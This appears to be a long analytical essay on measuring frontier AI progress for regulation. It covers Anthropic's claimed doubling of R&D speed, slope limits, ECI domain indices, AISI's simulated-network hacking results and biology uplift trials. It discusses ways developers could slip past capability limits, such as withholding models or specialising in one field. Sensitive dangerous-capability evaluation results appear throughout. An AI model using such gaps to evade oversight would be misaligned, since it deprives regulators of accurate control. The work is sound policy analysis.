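The figures in the Opus 4.7 card give a similar result. At 1.9 times the old slope, Anthropic's models would be about 12 points above the old line a year after the break. If 5.8 of those points came from a single jump, about 6.4 would remain, and the new slope would be about 1.5 times the old one. This calculation is rough because METR's fit uses more models and may have a different earlier slope.

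Anthropic's earlier models also came from training runs of very different sizes, so the old slope probably contains jumps too. Removing the jump only from the later period therefore makes the acceleration look smaller than it is. But if the Mythos run was unusually large for its time, an assessor who extends the steep line into 2027 would expect a similar jump every year.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. METR has confirmed that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a good reason to give METR's judgement some weight, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to enforce a limit using the index.

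Another possibility is that the 2025 break in Anthropic's trend repeats the industry's acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI also finds that acceleration in METR's time horizons, at 40%, and it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning. If Anthropic got the full benefit of those methods a year later, its index would also start rising faster a year later, without much help from AI.

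METR's results are consistent with this. When it included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. If the later slope was the same in both fits, the earlier slope for all developers must have been about a third steeper than Anthropic's. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025 and then caught up. Or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case benchmark scores would have overstated their earlier lead.

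The timing only partly fits the idea that Anthropic's acceleration was a late version of the one in 2024. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break, though it may have needed that time to scale the method up. Rodriguez reports METR's view that new hires, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. The economist Karthik Tadepalli also checked the catching-up explanation against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

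### Which curve fits best

Fitting two lines assumes that the speed of progress changed suddenly, but it may have increased smoothly. Suppose an index's growth rate rises steadily from 10 to 20 points a year over two years. An assessor who fits one line to each year will get slopes of 12.5 and 17.5 points a year, and will report that progress became 1.4 times faster at the midpoint, even though there was no sudden change then.

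Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this by comparing eight trend shapes, including a single straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and curves that bend upwards, one of which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each shape to the earliest data, measured how well it predicted the following six months, then added the next AI model and repeated the test. This method favours shapes that forecast well over those that only fit past data.

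It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML. On the first three, the pair of separate lines did best overall, and reasoning models both started higher and improved faster. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, perhaps because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on those conditions in training.

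Several upward-bending curves fit the data nearly as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI does not claim a precise growth rate. It also checked whether removing one observation changed which shape fit best, and often more than one shape remained plausible. The 2024 acceleration is therefore fairly well established, but its size and form are much less certain. An assessor has even less evidence about a break that is only a year old and appears mainly in one company's models.

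### How the threshold was met

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not by a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure of this than before, because its most concrete tests of research tasks had begun to saturate. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

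METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was technically correct, but no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and "about 2" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

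The readings rose through the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September to 1.7 in the card for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR said its own figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

On 9 November, in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a slope, and Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

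McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of Anthropic's progress, including where the company stands against its policy. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not mention its release.

Meeting the threshold does not limit how much the next model may gain. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to look for insider threats, and strengthen its security and alignment research. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic won't commit to following them on its own. A doubling would also be a very loose speed limit, because twice the earlier slope is about 27 points a year, almost double the frontier's recent pace on the public index.

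### Turning the slope into a limit

A limit on the slope works only once there are several models after the break. Suppose the values of record-setting models scatter around the line by about 1.5 points each, and the company trains one every two months. After six months the assessor has four points, and the standard error of the slope is about 4 points a year. If the company still gains 14 points a year, the assessor could easily measure anywhere from 6 to 22. After a year there are seven points, the standard error falls to about 1.7, and the range narrows to between 11 and 17. An assessor can confirm a doubling with some confidence after a year, but by then the company has already made the extra year's progress.

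The rule also has to fix the break date in advance, because someone who tries many dates and reports the one with the largest change will find an apparent acceleration even in random noise. The regulator can avoid this by announcing a date beforehand or by using a rolling comparison, such as the latest twelve months against a fixed baseline. The baseline must stay fixed. If a company doubled its pace from 14 to 28 points a year and kept it there, a comparison with the previous year would give a ratio of 1 from the second year onwards.

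Unreleased models matter more for measuring a slope than for measuring a single step. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three internal models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Zvi points out that with public models alone, one can still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. A company that improves at 26 points a year and withholds each model for four months is almost nine points ahead of its public record. The assessor should date each model by the end of its training, because a company could otherwise flatten its slope by postponing releases.

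It is also unclear what a company should do after it breaks a slope limit. No single model causes the breach, so withholding one from release may achieve little if the company keeps using it for research. The more natural remedy is to delay the next training run, which Anthropic says it has done. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account, reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January to improve its security and alignment work first. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. A regulator that imposed such a delay would depend on the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes, who would need to see the training schedule and be free to report what they find.

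## Sharp gains in dangerous domains that a general index can miss

A permitted step and a slope ratio both depend on a model's overall ability, so a gain confined to one field barely changes either of them. Suppose an index averages 40 equally weighted benchmarks, and a new model's scores imply a gain over the reference model of one point on 38 of them and six points on the two that test hacking. The index rises by (38 × 1 + 2 × 6)/40, or 1.25 points. If the hacking gain had also been one point, the index would have risen by one point, and the quarter-point difference is much smaller than the measurement error. The hacking gain would have to reach 41 points, about three years of progress at the frontier's recent pace, before the index gain reached a limit of three points.

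### How much of the ECI covers the dangerous fields

Epoch AI's current list for the index has 59 benchmarks. Two of them, Cybench and ExploitBench, test hacking. If all 59 counted equally, the model above would gain 1.17 points. No benchmark on the list is devoted to biology. GPQA Diamond and the broad knowledge tests include biology questions, but they don't measure whether a model can guide someone through lab work. The clearest test of AI research is PostTrainBench, in which an AI agent trains another model further. WeirdML and METR's time horizons cover some of the same skills.

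The ECI weights its benchmarks unequally. If all benchmarks are equally noisy and the model scores about 50% on each, a benchmark's weight is proportional to the square of its slope. If the two hacking benchmarks were as steep as ARC-AGI and the other 38 as shallow as WeirdML, each hacking benchmark would count almost seven times as much as any other, and the index would rise 2.3 points. With the slopes reversed, it would rise 1.04 points. Even the larger rise would leave the model under the limit.

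The best models also score at or near the maximum on both hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturates Cybench, and OpenAI reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench. A successor far better at hacking could hardly score higher on either.

### AISI's simulated attack

The best evidence of a jump in one field comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next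 best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI also uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no defenders and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore does not claim that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. However, AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and expects that a larger budget would have produced better results.

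A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' earlier report, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), had put GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10 and noted that it beat Mythos on various capture-the-flag tasks. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, but OpenAI released one in a few weeks.

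Ten attempts are too few to measure a step. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good and each finished 45% of the time, their totals would still differ by three or more completed runs about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the newer checkpoint was better. If so, a model can improve substantially without a new name or release, and assessors have to test every checkpoint that a company uses.

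AISI also estimates an 80% time horizon for hacking, limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend by a wide margin.

AISI puts the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, at 16 minutes. As a rough illustration, doubling that every 4.7 months would give about 40 minutes in early April 2026. Mythos Preview, announced that month, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

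Nobody can say exactly how far above the trend the two models are, because AISI's longest task takes 12 hours and both models complete almost every task in the set. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI does not know whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

### Missed gains or thresholds on a smooth path

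A general index misses a gain if a model has improved much more at hacking than its overall improvement would predict. But a model can also pass a dangerous level of hacking ability while improving evenly at everything. In that case, the index measured the gain correctly, and the reference model was already close to that level.

The results on The Last Ones fit a smooth path fairly well. If a model had the same chance of failing at every step and stopped when it failed, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, would finish all 32 in about 21% of attempts, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, would finish in about 46%. Opus 4.6 actually finished 0 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview 3 of 10. Both rates are lower than predicted, probably because some late steps are harder, but the difference between the models is about what steady improvement would produce. Going from 16 to 22 steps out of 32 is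 a gain of 0.79 in log-odds. That corresponds to four index points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and ten on one as shallow as WeirdML, so the results are compatible with a large general improvement and no special talent for hacking.

Epoch AI's evidence points more towards a real jump in one skill. Its Cyber ECI, an index combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five months). If the hacking trend rises 14 points a year, like the general one, Mythos Preview was about eight points above it. On general ability, outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the public trend, while Anthropic's own index put it 5.8 points above the company's own trend. The hacking jump was therefore probably larger than the general one, but the intervals are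 too wide to say by how much.

Most of those benchmarks test exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence of sharp gains there is much weaker. Disclosures of serious flaws by 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to partners who were searching their own software, so the rise may come from more searching. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

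An attacker needs both to find a flaw and to turn it into an attack, so the effect of a gain in one skill depends on the level of the other. A model that finds a usable flaw 20% of the time and turns it into an attack 50% of the time succeeds 10% of the time overall. Raising the second rate to 90% increases overall success only to 18%. If the model finds a flaw 90% of the time, the same improvement raises overall success from 45% to 81%. If Epoch AI is right about the earlier models, a jump in exploit development supplied the skill they lacked.

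GPT-5.5 is a less clear case. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* reports that the Pro version set a new record on the general index. Tech Jacks Solutions had listed GPT-5.4 Pro at 158 shortly before, so the gain was about one point, or 2.7 points in Epoch AI's revised June table. Being three months ahead of trend in hacking corresponds to about 3.5 points. A model that improved more or less evenly could easily produce these figures.

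GPT-6 Astra scored about two points above the previous ECI record, and it was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its safety framework. OpenAI cites Astra's ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI estimates that only about 65% of the flaws in the ExploitGym benchmark allow the required attack. If the same ceiling applies to OpenAI's runs, Astra solved 65% of what is attainable and its predecessor 47%, a gain of 0.76 in log-odds, compared with 0.53 without the adjustment. The adjusted gain corresponds to roughly four to ten index points, depending on the benchmark's slope. It is only loosely comparable to the two-point ECI gain, which is measured from the previous record, because Astra's predecessor may not have held that record.

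A general index would probably understate Mythos Preview's gain in exploit development, while Astra and GPT-5.5 look more like models that passed an important capability level with a moderate step. The difference matters less in practice than it seems. A limit of three points above the frontier would have let both OpenAI models through, even with a more accurate general index.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

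The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and attributed this to a common factor, g. AI models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks that go into it, though the lowest is 0.46. If a gain in hacking nearly always came with a similar gain in everything else, a general limit would cover it.

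The usual way to test for such a factor is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues used the first component as a measure of general capability. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with it, as did knowledge useful for weapons and hacking. The models they tested are now several generations old.

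Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeats the analysis on the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Every benchmark has a positive weight, and the main ones have similar weights, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. If all pairs of benchmarks were equally correlated, a share of one half would imply a correlation of about 0.5, well below the median of 0.73 between pairs in Epoch AI's other analysis. The two analyses use different benchmarks and models, and in this one Epoch AI estimated many missing scores from those of similar models.

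The second component is only borderline significant. It separates models that are good at long computer tasks but weaker on images and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic made the five models that score highest on it and OpenAI made the five that score lowest, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

Other studies differ on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilić that found a single factor. It attributes the conflict partly to test sets that don't cover all the relevant abilities. A set with two hacking benchmarks could hardly reveal a hacking factor even if one existed.

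Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. He points out that general intelligence in psychology means that abilities are correlated, not that there are many of them. A company could build a model that does many things well by training it separately for each one.

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers pay for all of them. Both worlds would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training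 data somewhat stronger evidence.

For a limit, the most important question about the general factor is whether capabilities rose together in the past only because of what companies chose to work on. If so, a general limit would give companies a reason to choose differently. A developer that had used up the three index points it was allowed could put its remaining effort into one profitable field that hardly counts towards the index.

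Even if hacking ability correlates strongly with general ability across models, a new model can gain much more in hacking than it gains overall. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across a set of models, and each model's hacking ability differs from its general level by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4. The correlation between the two is then 0.93. But the gap between a new model's hacking gain and its general gain has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, because the old and new models each have their own random difference. About one in seven models that gained three points overall would gain nine or more in hacking.

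### Indices with more than one dimension

Multidimensional item response theory gives each test-taker several abilities instead of one. With two abilities, the formula becomes

score = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the weights that the benchmark gives to them, and d is its difficulty. A school exam in physics might have a large weight for mathematics and a small one for reading.

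The Bayesian version of the ECI that includes human test-takers uses four abilities, which its builders named fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks on a computer) and legacy question-answering. It predicts held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional index fitted to the same data.

It has no separate ability for hacking, though, because the abilities come from the pattern of scores and few of the scores concern hacking. It groups multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology with FrontierMath under scientific knowledge, so a limit on that ability would apply to a developer's progress in mathematics and biology together.

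The axes are also hard to determine, because only 6% of the possible scores exist and the average test-taker has about six. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit found different sets of abilities. The builders had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people and some older models differently on the agentic scale.

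The effect of a limit on each ability would depend on how the axes are set in the fit. For example, a model that gains three points on each of two abilities would pass a four-point limit on each. But if the weights may take any sign, the assessor can turn both axes by 45 degrees and adjust the weights without changing any predicted score. The model would then have gained 4.2 points on one axis and nothing on the other, so it would fail. Restricting the weights to positive values, as the four-ability index does, rules out most such rotations but not necessarily all. A regulator would do better to choose the fields itself and decide in advance which benchmarks belong to each.

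Models trained for one field are the hardest for a general index to measure. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI value even if it is very capable in its own field. In June 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can write code that triggers known flaws. Epoch AI puts the best attainable score at 95% or less, so the model reached at least 90% of that maximum. CyberGym is not among the 59 benchmarks in the general index, so this result would not count towards a limit based on that index.

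### A separate limit for each dangerous field

AI Futures Project suggested giving risky abilities more weight in the index. That works poorly when a model jumps in a single field. The model at the start has six points in hacking and one in every other field, so hacking would need 40% of the total weight for the model to reach three points overall. Biology and AI research would each need 40% for the same protection, and the three weights can't add up to more than 100%.

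A regulator could instead limit the gain in each dangerous field separately. Epoch AI now publishes the Cyber ECI with its other domain indices, and has added 34 hacking benchmarks to the data because the general set has almost none. Epoch fits all the benchmarks together, then re-estimates each model's ability from the hacking scores alone. A model can have a Cyber ECI without a general one, so the rule could cover models like Mythos Preview.

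The joint fit makes every domain index rise at about the same pace as the general index. If all models began to improve at hacking twice as fast as at everything else, the fit would mostly give the hacking benchmarks steeper slopes, and the hacking index would still rise at the usual pace. Epoch AI therefore says that domain values can show a one-off jump but not a long-term trend. That suits a permitted step, which compares two neighbouring models, but a regulator that wants to know whether progress in hacking is speeding up would need something like AISI's time horizons.

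The data are also patchy. Epoch AI's June analysis covers about fifteen benchmarks, but Epoch read some of the scores off published charts, and the test conditions differ widely. AISI reports a model's average over single attempts. OpenAI counts a task on its own simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so a model with a 10% chance per attempt solves the task 81% of the time. One benchmark tests defence, and none of those that still separate the best models tests the search for flaws in source code. The Cyber Weapon Index from Booz Allen, a US government contractor, scores that search separately from a model's progress through a complete attack, and a regulator should probably do the same.

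A rule could also cover every field by stopping a model if its largest gain in any field exceeds the limit. This protects against a jump in a field that nobody had listed as dangerous, but false alarms become more likely as the number of fields grows. Suppose a domain gain has a standard error of 2.5 points, the limit is five, and a model has truly gained two points in every field. Each field's measured gain then has a 12% chance of exceeding the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one field exceeds it is 31% with three fields and 71% with ten. It is therefore better to apply the limit to a short list of dangerous fields and treat unusual gains elsewhere only as a reason for closer inspection.

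### Pass/fail thresholds

Limits on gains, whether general or in one domain, can't stop a model that takes a small step past a dangerous level. Stopping such a model requires a threshold on a single benchmark that applies regardless of the reference model's score. Nearly saturated benchmarks are still useful for this. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that hacking test suites become less informative about the strongest models as pass rates rise, but can still confirm that a model has reached a given level.

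Developers already use thresholds, but often don't attach numbers to them. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its second threshold for biological risk. Expert teams had used the model on research tasks, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He also doubts that Anthropic's method would catch the decisive change in advance, since each model is only modestly better than the last.

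Biology is especially hard to put on an index because the risk depends on what a person can do with the model's help. The UK's AISI measures this in trials with people. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. The result is a ratio between two groups of people, and repeating the trial for every new model would take far longer than running a benchmark. The trial is needed only when quicker tests suggest that a model is close to the threshold.

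### A combined rule

Suppose a rule allows a general gain of three points and a gain of five points in each of hacking, biology and AI research. It also requires extra safeguards, such as restricting hacking features to vetted customers, if a model finishes a simulated attack in at least 4 of 10 attempts. Four models that gained normally in biology and AI research might then fare like this:

| New model | General gain | Hacking gain | Attacks finished | Result |
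|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves evenly | 2 | 2 | 0 of 10 | Passes |
| Improves a lot at everything | 4 | 4 | 1 of 10 | Over the general limit |
| Jumps in hacking | 1.25 | 6 | 2 of 10 | Over the hacking limit |
| Improves slightly | 1 | 1 | 5 of 10 | Needs extra safeguards |

A general limit alone would stop only the second model. The developer of the last model may release it once the safeguards are in place, because a one-point gain is little reason to hold it back. Anthropic already separates ability from access this way, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards.

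Measurement error makes the rule much less reliable. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the third model's measured hacking gain would exceed five points only about two thirds of the time. A model that truly gained two points overall and in each dangerous field, within every limit, would still appear to break at least one limit 48% of the time, assuming independent errors and a standard error of 1.5 points for the general index. Errors shared between fields would lower that figure somewhat, but it would remain high enough for developers to object.

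Raising the limit for each field from five points to eight would nearly eliminate false alarms, but it would also let the third model through about 80% of the time. Halving the standard error instead would keep false alarms as low and catch the third model 79% of the time, but it would take about four times as many independent benchmarks per field.

The threshold is noisy too. A model that finishes the attack 60% of the time on average would trigger it in 95% of tests, while one that finishes 30% of the time would trigger it in 35%. In AISI's results, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview would have triggered it, but the April checkpoint and GPT-5.5 would not. A threshold of one finished attack would have caught all three. An assessor could also use the average number of steps completed, which changes more gradually and gives some warning.

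### What the separate tests cost

Good tests of dangerous abilities are scarce. AISI has only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, has timed few people on them, and in May had two simulated networks. One new long task that is unusually easy or hard for models could change its estimates noticeably. AISI is building harder networks with active defences, but this will take time and skilled people. A regulator would have to compete for those people.

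Outsiders also can't check these tests as easily as ordinary ones. A realistic biology test may contain information that nobody should publish, and a hacking test stops being useful once developers can train on it. Popular coding benchmarks have contained many faulty tasks. If a quarter of the tasks in a restricted test were faulty, few people could notice. A regulator could let cleared experts from several countries review the tasks, then publish only the pass rates and how much error each review found.

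Domain limits can also hurt defenders. The same ability that lets Mythos Preview write attacks helps a software company confirm that a suspected flaw is real, so its engineers waste less time on false reports. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access, said models like it did the equivalent of a year of the company's security testing in under three weeks. The company used the model for free, so its praise isn't neutral, but other partners also reported useful finds. If a hacking limit stops a model, the rule should probably still let vetted defenders use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.
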